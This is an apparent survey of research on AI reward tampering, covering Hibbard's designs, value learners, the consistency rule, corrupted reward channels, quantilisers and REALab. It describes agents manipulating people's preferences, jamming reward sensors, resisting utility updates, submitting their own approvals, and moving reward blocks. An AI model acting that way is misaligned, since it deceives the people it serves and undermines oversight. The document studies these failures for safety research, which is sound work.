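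Hutter thought AIXI might hack into its reward signal directly if there were no people to manipulate, but he expected it to resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because the hack would be unlikely to help it survive in the long run. Ring and Orseau's later work weakens this argument, because their reinforcement learner falsifies only its reward and can still see well enough to protect itself. Manipulating people may even help an agent survive, since contented people have less reason to switch it off.

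Hibbard's own 2001 proposal had this weakness. He suggested that AI systems should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as their reward. He later conceded that such a system might alter people to make them express more happiness. His 2015 book illustrates the danger with an agent that first gets its reward by helping someone and then operates on that person's brain, after which it gets the reward whether it helps or not.

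A model-based utility function, which the agent computes from states of its learned model, does not prevent corruption of the reward generator if those states include people's satisfaction. Suppose a cleaning robot's utility is the average satisfaction of the people in an office, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sweeping would raise it from 0.5 to 0.7, and convincing everyone that dust is harmless would raise it to 0.9. Covering its own camera would not make anyone more satisfied, so the robot has no reason to do that. But it has good reason to change people's minds, because its model correctly predicts that they will be more satisfied.

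*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries works better than constantly encouraging good habits. It therefore helps her to eat badly without guilt. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified. Recommender systems face the same incentive. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recounts how researchers formalised in 2022 the way such systems can gain by shifting users' preferences towards whatever is easier to satisfy.

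### One agent to observe and another to act

In his first design, proposed in 2012, Hibbard wanted the agent to learn people's values because people cannot write them down accurately. He cites a psychology survey by Muehlhauser and Helm that describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed over the photograph the man had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard also points to machine translation, where programs that learn from large samples of real language do better than programs that follow linguists' rules.

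Learning human values would take a powerful AI system, but a powerful system is safe only if it already has the right values. To avoid this circularity, Hibbard splits the work between two agents. The observing agent finds and reports the most probable model of its interaction history h₀, and does nothing else. The acting agent then uses that model to define its utility function.

The history has to include actions, because otherwise the observing agent could not learn how people respond to them. Hibbard therefore has many separate agents, which he calls surrogates, act in its place. In the 2015 version, each surrogate talks to one person and has no contact with the other surrogates, so none learns enough about society to be a threat.

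Hibbard proves that the observing agent will report its model accurately and take no other action. The agent has no explicit utility function, but it maximises P(h₀ | q) ρ(q), the same score that Hibbard's earlier agent used to choose its model. The history h₀ is complete before the search begins, so the agent cannot change it or raise the score by reporting a different model. The history may show what people intend to do with the model, but the agent makes no predictions, so the effects of its report do not influence its choice.

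Hibbard also gives a procedure that always finds the most probable model, which his paper on model-based utility functions had lacked. One possible program lists the observations in h₀ in a table, so it reproduces the history with probability 1. If this program is n bits long, every longer program has a lower score, so the agent has to check only the finite number of programs of up to n bits. That number is still far too large in practice, since there are more than 10³⁰⁰ programs of up to 1,000 bits.

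The proposition about the observing agent is sound but narrow. It concerns an agent that computes one formula exactly, but a real program would have to approximate it. It also doesn't cover the surrogates, which do act in the world. Much of the first stage's safety therefore depends on Hibbard's assumption that the surrogates are safe and have roughly human-level ability.

### Simulated people judge simulated futures

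Hibbard has people judge a simulated future as they were when the acting agent started work. If the agent instead asked each modelled person at the end of that future how satisfied they were, it could choose a future in which it had made them easier to please. The agent runs two copies of the model, one to simulate the future and the other to hold the person as they were at the start. It connects the two so that the person can explore the sights and sounds of the future for a short time and then give it a mark between 0 and 1. Parents or guardians answer for young children.

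Let w(d, x, h) be the average mark that person d, as they were at the end of history x, gives to the world at the end of history h. The utility is then

u(x, h) = (1/N) Σ f(w(d, x, h)), summing over the N people d on a list

This leaves out the average over hidden states, which works as before. In the first design, x is always h₀. The agent's utility therefore doesn't depend on what people value later, so the agent cannot raise it by changing those values.

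When the acting agent starts, the designers compile the list of people then alive. If the list could include future people, the agent could raise its average by creating some who were very easy to please.

The function f always rises with a person's mark, but more and more slowly, so it gives more weight to people who give low marks. Hibbard doesn't choose a particular function, but f(w) = (3w − w²)/2 meets his requirements. With this choice, raising one person's mark from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.24 to the sum, while raising another's from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.14.

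In his book, Hibbard presents f as a compromise between a plain average and John Rawls's view that inequalities should benefit the worst-off most. An agent that maximised only the lowest mark would do nothing for anyone else, and if nothing could raise that mark, the agent would have nothing to improve. Hibbard compares f to progressive taxation.

The compromise gives minorities limited protection. Suppose ten people all give a mark of 0.5, and an action would lower one person's mark to 0 and raise the other nine to 0.6. With the f above, the nine gains total 0.855 and the loss is 0.625, so the agent would take the action. A function that curved more sharply would prevent this, and Hibbard acknowledges that the protection depends on the choice of f.

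Hibbard argues that the agent would at least not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction almost the lowest possible mark. He also expects the agent to avoid anything that a large majority would abhor. Both claims assume that the modelled people can recognise a bad future.

They might not, because the agent searches for whichever futures get the highest marks. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* warns that some possible worlds are extremely bad but look good enough to pass an inspection. An unrestricted search would eventually find them, even if nobody had designed them to deceive. It would also find worlds that are both attractive and good, but the inspection would pass both kinds. Hibbard's judges see only a short stretch of each future at a time, so they might give high marks to a world where everyone seems cheerful because nobody dares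 to complain.

### Frozen values and updated values

Another problem with judging by people's original values is that values change. Hibbard suggests that we would not want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and he expects later generations to feel the same about ours. He therefore wants the acting agent to relearn its model regularly, perhaps at every step, and to adopt people's current values each time. The people on the previous list would decide by consensus who belongs on the new one.

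Once later people are the judges, the agent also needs a rule for people who have died. Hibbard gives each of them a mark of 0. Suppose three people give marks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and ignore f for simplicity. The average is 0.6. If the agent left the dead out of the average, the death of the least satisfied person would raise it to 0.85. With a mark of 0, the death lowers the average to about 0.57, so the agent has no incentive to cause it.

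Updating creates a dilemma. An agent that expects later people to judge its work can gain by making them easier to please, while an agent that judges every future by today's people can gain by preventing the next update, just as a realistic agent would resist a correction to its utility function. Hibbard makes updating part of the agent's program, so the agent does not choose whether to update. His proof that an agent keeps its utility function therefore doesn't apply, but an agent that can rewrite its program might still remove the update.

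Carroll and colleagues later showed both sides of the dilemma in one example. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates this at −100 per step, but once he has changed, he rates it at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total from converting him is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third. If the system uses only Bob's initial ratings, it leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it keeps him that way, and converts him again if he recovers. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because Bob would express the same preferences again.

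Frozen values don't even ensure that the agent leaves people's values alone. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial wishes would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he was. Hibbard's first design removes the motive to change people to get higher ratings from them, but the agent could still change them because their earlier selves would approve, or as a side effect of something else.

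*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the dilemma more generally. A system that follows a snapshot of a person's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments if those preferences change over time. If preferences form partly through interaction with the system, the system helps produce the signals it is trying to satisfy.

### An agent that predicts its own values

Hibbard's second design, the self-modeling agent, grew out of a different problem. An agent with limited computing power may want to buy more, but it cannot work out what it would do with the extra power without already having it. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Hibbard proposed that the agent learn the answer from its own record.

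At each step t, the agent looks back at every earlier action and calculates how well things have gone since. For the action at step i, the value is

V = [u(hᵢ) + γ u(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱ u(hₜ)] / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

Here hᵢ is the history up to step i. The numerator is the discounted sum of the utilities so far. Dividing by the denominator scales it up to the sum that an endless run of similar steps would give, so that the agent can compare recent actions with old ones. For example, with γ = 0.5 and a utility of 0.4 on each of two steps, the numerator is 0.6. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.8, the discounted sum if every later step also had a utility of 0.4.

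The agent then adds these values to its history, as if they were observations, and finds the most probable model of the extended history h′. This model can predict the value r that would follow a possible next action a. The agent chooses the action with the highest average prediction:

v(ha) = Σ P(r | h′a) r, summing over possible values r

The agent doesn't simulate its future beyond the next action. If its values went up each of the last few times it added memory, it can predict that more memory will help again without working out how. In a letter to Benja Fallenstein, Hibbard (2015) discussed Fallenstein's similar example of a model that is far too small to simulate the real world but could still learn that better hardware leads to higher scores. Chess programs provide some support, since search depth has a known relationship to playing strength, so people can predict how well an improved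 program will play before building it.

A model-based utility function risks circularity because the utility depends on the model, the model has to explain the recorded values, and the values depend on the utility. Hibbard avoids this by computing utility from a model that the agent learned at an earlier step.

This approach also helps with updates to the utility function. In his letter, Hibbard connects the approach to what Armstrong calls motivated value selection, the conflict between learning future values and following current ones. The self-modeling agent learns to predict the output of its whole evaluation procedure, including any updates, so an update need not conflict with what the agent is trying to maximise. The designers still have to decide whose judgements go into the recorded values.

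### Measuring how people have changed

In one of the two designs that Hibbard (2015) considers in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, the agent uses the same judges for all its past actions and replaces them with more recent people as time passes. The record would then show no link between the agent's actions and changes in the judges. But each time the agent chose an action, it would treat the judges as permanent, even though its program kept replacing them. Hibbard warns that the agent might modify itself to stop the replacements.

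Alternatively, the values could come from people as they were just before each action. The agent would then learn to follow people's values as they change, which is what the designers want. Hibbard warns that the agent would also have an incentive to change people. The incentive is indirect. An action cannot alter the people who judge it, but it can change people so that they value all later actions more highly, and the agent learns from the whole record. If people valued the robot's actions at about 0.8 until it began a campaign to lower their standards, and at about 1.1 afterwards, its model might well associate campaigning with high values.

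Hibbard chooses the second option and adds a safeguard. Let V(n) be the value of the action at step i when people as they were at step n judge everything from step i to the present:

V(n) = Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ u(hₙ, hⱼ) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹), summing over steps j from i to t

The people just before the action give V(i − 1). The difference for people at a later step n is

δ(n) = V(n) − V(i − 1)

Both values cover the same events with the same weights, and the agent uses the same model of the world for both. Only the judges differ. If δ(n) is positive, people at step n think better of those events than people did before the action, which may mean that the agent has made them easier to please. The designers choose one of three conditions for an acceptable action:

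| Condition | Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ(n) ≤ 0 for every n from i to t | Later people never judge the events more favourably |
| 2 | Σ δ(n) ≤ 0 | They do not judge them more favourably on average |
| 3 | Σ (n − i + 1) δ(n) ≤ 0 | Same as Condition 2, but later changes count for more |

The agent records V(i − 1) as the action's value if the action meets the chosen condition, and 0, the lowest possible value, if it doesn't. Hibbard says Condition 3 requires a straight line fitted to the differences to slope downward. That description is correct if the line has to pass through zero at the step before the action, where the difference is zero by definition.

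Suppose the cleaning robot stops sweeping and starts playing recordings about the benefits of a little dirt. The discount γ is 0.5, and two steps have passed. People as they were before the recordings would rate the floor 0.4 on both steps. Just after the recordings start, people are irritated and would rate it 0.2 on both steps. A step later, the recordings have convinced them, and they would rate it 0.55.

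| Judges | Mark for each step | V | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before the action | 0.4 | 0.8 | |
| People just after it | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| People a step later | 0.55 | 1.1 | +0.3 |

Condition 1 fails because one of the differences is positive. Condition 2 holds, since −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1. Condition 3 fails, since 1 × (−0.4) + 2 × 0.3 = +0.2. With Condition 1 or 3, the agent records a value of 0 for playing the recordings. With Condition 2, it records 0.8, even though the recordings have worked, because people's early irritation outweighs their later approval.

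Whether Condition 3 allows an action also depends on the order of the changes. If people had been charmed at first and annoyed later, the differences would have been +0.3 and −0.4, and the weighted sum would have been −0.5, so Condition 3 would have allowed the action.

### Where the rule goes wrong

Hibbard describes δ as the increase in value attributable to the action's effect on people. But the formula compares people before and after the action, so it includes every change in their values, whatever caused it. Suppose the robot only sweeps, while a newspaper article persuades the office to worry less about dust. If people's marks for the same events rise from 0.4 to 0.5, δ is +0.2 at both steps, and all three conditions fail. The robot would record a value of 0 whether it swept, stood still or did anything else.

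The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose people's standards rise for unrelated reasons, which lowers their marks by 0.15, while the robot's recordings raise the marks by 0.1. The marks fall by 0.05 overall, so δ is negative and the recordings meet all three conditions.

A better test would compare people with how they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues use this comparison to define influence: a system influences someone's values if those values develop differently than they would have without its intervention. Hibbard's agent could in principle simulate both cases with its model, and some later designs use a related idea, the counterfactual reward function. But "doing nothing" may be hard to define. In an office that relies on a robot, people's opinions might change a great deal if it suddenly stood still.

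Even with a perfect comparison, the rule would penalise honest persuasion. Suppose people give a polished floor only 0.4 because they wrongly believe the polish is poisonous. The robot shows them reliable evidence that it is safe, and they then give the floor 0.7. Nobody has manipulated them, but δ is positive, so the robot records a value of 0. The rule would also penalise a teacher or therapist who helped people appreciate their lives. Carroll and colleagues point out that such influence can be the main reason for building an educational or therapeutic system.

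The rule also applies in only one direction. An action that makes people harder to please passes every condition, even if the agent does it by lying. Although the agent has no direct reason to do this, it would have no reason to avoid doing it as a side effect.

Gains and losses can cancel out between people as well as over time. V is an average over everyone, so even Condition 1, the strictest, allows the robot to win over one half of the office if the other half becomes equally dissatisfied. Suppose two people each give a mark of 0.4, and the robot's actions change their marks to 0.7 and 0.1. Without f, the average is still 0.4 and δ is 0. With the f used earlier, the weighted average falls from 0.52 to about 0.48, so δ is negative. The weighting that protects the worse-off in the utility function therefore makes this manipulation more likely to pass the condition. Calculating δ separately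 for each person would prevent it, but the rule would then penalise even more innocent actions, since someone's opinion is nearly always improving.

The rule may also respond slowly. Just after the recordings start, the agent can calculate only the first difference, −0.4, so the action passes all three conditions and has a value of 0.8. Conditions 1 and 3 don't reduce that value to 0 until a step later. Manipulation that took years to work would keep its value for years. The agent also calculates δ with the model it had before the action, which might not correctly predict how a new method of persuasion would change people.

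Carroll and colleagues propose a different test, which calls a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person whom the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This test requires approval from the earlier and later selves alike, whereas Hibbard's rule treats growing approval as a warning sign. It rules out converting Bob, because his original self objects. But it also rules out leaving a converted Bob alone if the system does anything else he once disliked, and in many cases doing nothing is the only policy that passes. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including this one, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One that banned all influence on people's values also left doing nothing as the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

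### Hibbard's doubts about proof

Hibbard didn't claim to have proved either design safe. In the 2012 paper he writes that he "cannot offer a proof" that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He also acknowledges that its judges look at a future without living through it, and that real people's values do not meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function.

Another difficulty with the second design is that its rule assigns a value of 0 only to past actions. Whether it prevents similar actions in future depends on how well the agent's model generalises. After playing recordings has been given a value of 0, the robot may learn to avoid changing people's standards, or it may learn only to avoid playing recordings, and might then try posters. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the model would prevent all such actions, but thinks it may be possible to estimate the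 probability that it will.

Hibbard does show that an idealised agent would keep a version of the rule. In his book, he writes the rule into an ordinary utility function that equals 0 for any history in which a past action fails the chosen condition. His earlier proposition implies that an agent with unlimited computing power would not replace this function. The proposition does not cover the self-modeling agent, which has to approximate and which its environment may be able to modify.

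The idealised version is also much harsher. If people became easier to please after a single action, for reasons unrelated to it, Condition 1 could keep the agent's utility at 0 for as long as the change lasted. During that time the agent would have little basis for preferring one action to another.

Hibbard suggests estimating the errors in the model and the utility function, instead of relying on a proof, and letting the agent act only when those errors are small enough. He also proposes testing each design in a simulated world. The simulation would run to the end before anyone looked at the results, so the agent could not have a conversation with its testers. His full proposal has eight parts, and he warns that anything so complex is likely to contain errors.

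## Learning a utility function from a reward that may be corrupted

Hibbard's rule compares people before and after an action and discards the reward if they have become easier to please. Another approach is for the agent to treat the reward as evidence about the utility function its designers have in mind, which it does not know. Whether such an agent tampers with its reward depends on how it reasons from this evidence. The most obvious version does tamper, even though a false reward would seem to be of no use to an agent trying to learn the utility function.

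### Dewey's pool of utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise reward, which is not the goal people have. His value learner starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule P(u | h), which gives the probability that the candidate u is the right one after the interaction history h. Leaving out the agent's later choices for simplicity, the value of an action a is

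V(a) = Σ P(h′ | ha) Σ P(u | h′) u(h′), summing over complete future histories h′ and candidates u

The agent scores each future using the beliefs about u that it would have in that future. *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's workplace or to her home. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting it at work, and a delivery has a utility of 1 in the right place and 0 in the wrong one. Flying straight to her workplace has an expected utility of 0.6. If the drone can ask her first, and the delay reduces utility by 0.1, asking has an expected utility of 0.9. So the drone asks, even though nobody programmed it to seek information.

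Now suppose that asking carries no penalty but her workplace is far away, so a correct delivery there is worth only 0.5. An open question is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. A leading question that always gets the answer "home" is worth 1 if P(u | h) treats every answer as true. The drone would ask the leading question, and 60% of the time it would take the sandwich to the wrong place. A better rule would ignore answers that the drone itself had produced, but Dewey's definition leaves the choice of rule to the designers. Everitt and Hutter therefore say that it "depends" whether value learning prevents wireheading.

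### A chess player with two sets of beliefs

Everitt and Hutter develop a version in which the only evidence is a reward. Their agent plays chess, takes a single action and receives a single reward. The action leads to a state s, which includes the board position and the condition of the agent's sensors. A judge who knows the true utility function gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and the sensors either pass this value on unchanged or distort it.

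The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, is an ordinary environment model. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the agent then observes the reward r. If the agent has jammed its sensor at 1, then B(1 | s) = 1. The second, C, concerns the goal. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and C takes rewards at face value, so a reward r in state s is possible under u only if u(s) = r. This gives

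C(r | s) = Σ C(u), summing over candidates u with u(s) = r

C(u | s, r) = C(u) / C(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise

The second line is Bayes' theorem. Observing a reward eliminates every candidate inconsistent with it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

With these beliefs, three kinds of agent differ only in what they average:

Reward agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

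Utility agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) u(s)

Value learner: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

The utility agent, the kind Hibbard proposed, gains nothing from a false reward, but it needs a goal matched to its model. The reward agent works without such a match, though it will tamper with its sensor if it can. The value learner seems to combine both advantages.

The value learner is equivalent to the reward agent. Once it has observed r in state s, the only candidate utility functions left are those with u(s) = r, so the average of u(s) over them is r. Replacing that average with r turns the third formula into the first, provided at least one candidate fits the reward. The value learner would therefore jam its sensor at 1 and conclude that the true utility function gives its present state a utility of 1.

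### The consistency rule

Everitt and Hutter solve this by restricting the agent's choices. It may take an action only if, in every state s to which the action might lead,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

They assume that this equation holds whenever the sensors work properly, so a mismatch reveals tampering. The designers do not have to list the forbidden actions or find the sensors in the agent's model. Their analogy is a person checking whether there is milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change how likely the person thinks milk is, but seeing the milk should. If someone decides to look while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes, they can predict what they will see, so seeing it gives them no information about the fridge.

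With the rule in place, the value learner's formula simplifies in two steps:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The first line replaces B(r | s) with C(r | s), as the rule permits. The second line follows because, for any state s and candidate u, only the reward r = u(s) is consistent with both. For this reward, C(r | s) C(u | s, r) = C(u), and for every other reward the product is 0. The sum over rewards therefore equals C(u), and the formula no longer depends on the observed reward. The agent now behaves like a utility agent whose utility function is the average of the candidates, weighted by the agent's beliefs before it acts.

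Their worked example has two candidate utility functions. Under ordinary chess, which has a weight of 2/3, a loss is worth −1. Under "losing chess", which has a weight of 1/3, a loss is worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 under both. The agent can either hold a draw, which we treat as the neutral result, or lose on purpose.

| Action | Rewards according to B | Rewards according to C | Value for the reward agent | Constrained agent |
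|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw, sensor intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Allowed, worth 0 |
| Lose, sensor intact | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1/3 | Allowed, worth −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor jammed at 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 1 | Excluded |
| Draw, sensor jammed at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Allowed, worth 0 |

With the rule, the value learner draws the game. Without it, the learner would choose the third action, lose, observe a reward of 1 and become certain that losing was the goal.

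The last row shows that the rule permits some tampering. Under the theorem, the agent has no motive to tamper, and Everitt and Hutter expect that to be enough in most cases, because altering a sensor usually takes deliberate effort. They accept that the agent might still alter one by accident, or that someone else might.

More awkwardly, the rule applies to every state an action might lead to, however unlikely. If moving a rook has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the sensor, the rule can exclude that move. In a realistic model every action has some chance of doing this, so the agent might have no actions left to choose from. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action satisfies the rule, and ask whether a looser rule that held on average over states would be enough.

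### Making the two beliefs agree

The theorem also assumes that B and C match wherever the sensors are intact, and it is not obvious how to build such an agent. One suggestion is to let the agent learn B and then calculate C from a few states where the designers are sure the reward is undistorted. In the chess example, if B gives a probability of 2/3 to a reward of −1 after an honest loss, then ordinary chess must have a weight of 2/3. An honest draw would not help, since both candidates give it 0. Each trusted state gives at most one equation for each possible reward, so with ten candidates and seven rewards the designers need at least two trusted states.

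Those numbers come from a small experiment by Everitt and Hutter. Their agents chose among 20 states, each pairing one of five ordinary situations with one of four sensor conditions: intact, reversing the sign of the reward, stuck at −3, or stuck at 3. The reward agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered C accurately from two trusted states, and with most settings the rule allowed it to choose only states with an intact sensor.

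This checks the algebra more than the practicality of the design. The experimenters had built B from a set of weights on the same ten candidates, so a matching C was certain to exist. In a real application, the true utility function might not be among the candidates, and the paper leaves open how closely B and C must agree. Calculating B from C would guarantee agreement, but the designers would have to specify how each state distorts the reward. If they could do that, they could tell the agent to maximise the undistorted reward and would not need the rule.

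### Learning first and acting afterwards

The chess player acts only once, so it never uses what it learns. The consistency rule ensures that the agent's beliefs about u after an action, averaged over the rewards it might observe, equal its beliefs before the action. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that this property is not enough for an agent that keeps acting.

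In their example, which is also about chess, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides, so that if it plays white, it is rewarded when black wins, and vice versa. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the agent's average belief stays the same. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would win half its games against this opponent and could lose nearly all of them, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to almost 1.

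Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's behaviour cannot change what it expects to learn on average. They call it uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the coin example shows that some unriggable processes can be influenced.

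They illustrate the difference between uninfluenceable and unriggable learning with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which gives a reward of 10, or a doctor, which gives 1. If the parents always agree, the answer reveals a fact that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent answers at random, the child expects the same average answer from both, so the process is unriggable. The child can still influence the result, because in half the cases the parents would disagree and its career would depend on which one it asked. If the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can rig the process by asking its mother to get the higher reward. Some later designs, such as direct learning, are meant to be uninfluenceable.

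### States that misreport their own reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask how well any agent could do if it did not know which rewards to trust. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the agent always knows its current state and the next state depends only on that state and the agent's action. They give each state a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the observed one. In one of their examples, a robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In another, a real agent learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score while it lost every race. The model therefore covers faulty measures as well as tampering.

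They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew everything from the start. Their first theorem is that if any true reward can occur with any observed reward, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each possible world with its opposite. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In the first world both readings are correct, and in the second both are reversed. The robot observes the same rewards in either world, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − p per step in the first world and p in the second. One of these losses is at least 0.5, so in the worst case the robot can do no better than choose a room by tossing a coin.

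This is not very surprising, since observations in such a world carry no information about the true reward. The second theorem, which is more troubling, assumes that at most a few states are corrupt, that many states have a high true reward, and that the agent can go to any state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that treats the observed reward as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. In the worst case, both have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt.

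Suppose there are ten such states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two are corrupt. After exploring, the second agent settles in the state it considers best, say the one showing 1. But the true reward there might be 0.1, while the state showing 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The agent then loses 0.9 at every step from then on. If it distrusted perfect scores and settled in the state showing 0.9, a different pair of corrupt states would cause an equally large loss.

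So treating the reward as evidence does not help if the agent cannot tell which evidence is false. This does not contradict the theorem about the consistency rule, which assumes beliefs that match wherever the sensors work. An agent with such beliefs already has a good deal of information about where the sensors fail.

### Letting states give evidence about each other

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of the shower only by standing in it, so nothing contradicts a false reading there. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" when the agent can learn about the reward of one state while in another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot might ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful.

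"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if each state meets one of two conditions. Either the agent can get a reading of that state's reward from a state that the designers know to be safe, or it can get readings from more than 2q states, where q is the greatest possible number of corrupt states. Under the second condition, the agent can find the true reward by majority vote. If q is 1 and the shower, the kitchen and the hall all provide a reading for the shower, at least two of the three readings are right. If the agent then maximises the expected true reward, its average regret falls to zero over time.

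Several methods provide feedback of this kind to different degrees. Stories can describe almost any situation, and an agent can hear them almost anywhere. A person can carefully evaluate a past situation once the agent is back in the laboratory. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the reward from a person's actions, but those actions mostly concern states only a few steps away. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which such an agent misperceives what a person does in one state and has no evidence from anywhere else. The agent stays in that state permanently because it thinks the person wants it to.

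The vote also depends on the limit q, which is a reasonable assumption when a few places have bad sensors but not when people carry a prejudice from room to room. An agent may also be able to add false data to the vote. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, imagine an AI system that governs a city and learns what residents want through a website. It discovers that it can submit preferences itself, and soon it approves all its own actions, including the submission of these approvals. The system that learns from this feedback might penalise such behaviour at first, but an agent that plans far enough ahead could accept the penalty and keep supplying false data until it received high rewards.

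### Choosing at random from the better options

An agent that cannot cross-check its rewards can still protect itself somewhat by not seeking the highest one. Everitt and colleagues use a quantiliser, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor, which picks at random from all the options above some threshold. Their agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least δ and stays in the one it picked.

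Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of which is corrupt, and rewards are spread out so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states reach any threshold δ. With δ = 0.968, about 32 states qualify. The chance of picking the corrupt one is about 1/32, and any other choice gives a true reward of at least 0.968. The expected true reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 31/32, or about 0.94. In general, with q corrupt states out of N, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/N), and the average regret is at most

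1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

This comes to about 0.06 in the example, whereas both earlier agents could have a regret close to 1. Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones that a maximiser would choose.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. They compared quantilisers with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best. They also compared them with softmax, a variant of Q-learning that chooses more randomly. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

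| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed an average reward of about 0.92, but almost none of it was true reward, because the agent stayed on the corrupt tile. The quantilisers did much better, particularly when there were several goal tiles. Individual runs varied widely, presumably because the results depended on which tile the agent happened to pick.

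In the first row, each quantiliser should average about 0.45, because no tile has a reward between 0.1 and 0.9 and so all three thresholds select the same two tiles. But the averages differ widely, which suggests that the agents in the experiment did not follow the definition exactly. The guarantee above also does not cover this grid, since most of its tiles have a low reward.

Quantilisation is also hard to scale up. An agent usually can't earn a high reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among whole policies. If it picked at random from the policies with the highest rewards, those policies might all be routes to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a version that requires the policies to earn their rewards in different states, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use because the agent would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

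### REALab: rewards stored in movable blocks

Three years later, a group at DeepMind that included several of the same researchers began testing neural-network agents for reward tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world with no separate channel for rewards. The simulator records each reward as the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads the reward from their positions. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later readings.

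In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. An agent that learned from ordinary rewards ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks, which it carried off, because moving a block changed the reading by far more than collecting an apple did.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried to remove this incentive with two changes. First, the agent learns from approval instead of reward. A supervisor rates how good an action is, including its later consequences, so the agent can choose the action with the highest rating without planning ahead. Second, at each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. The rating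 changes only how often the agent will choose the action it asked about.

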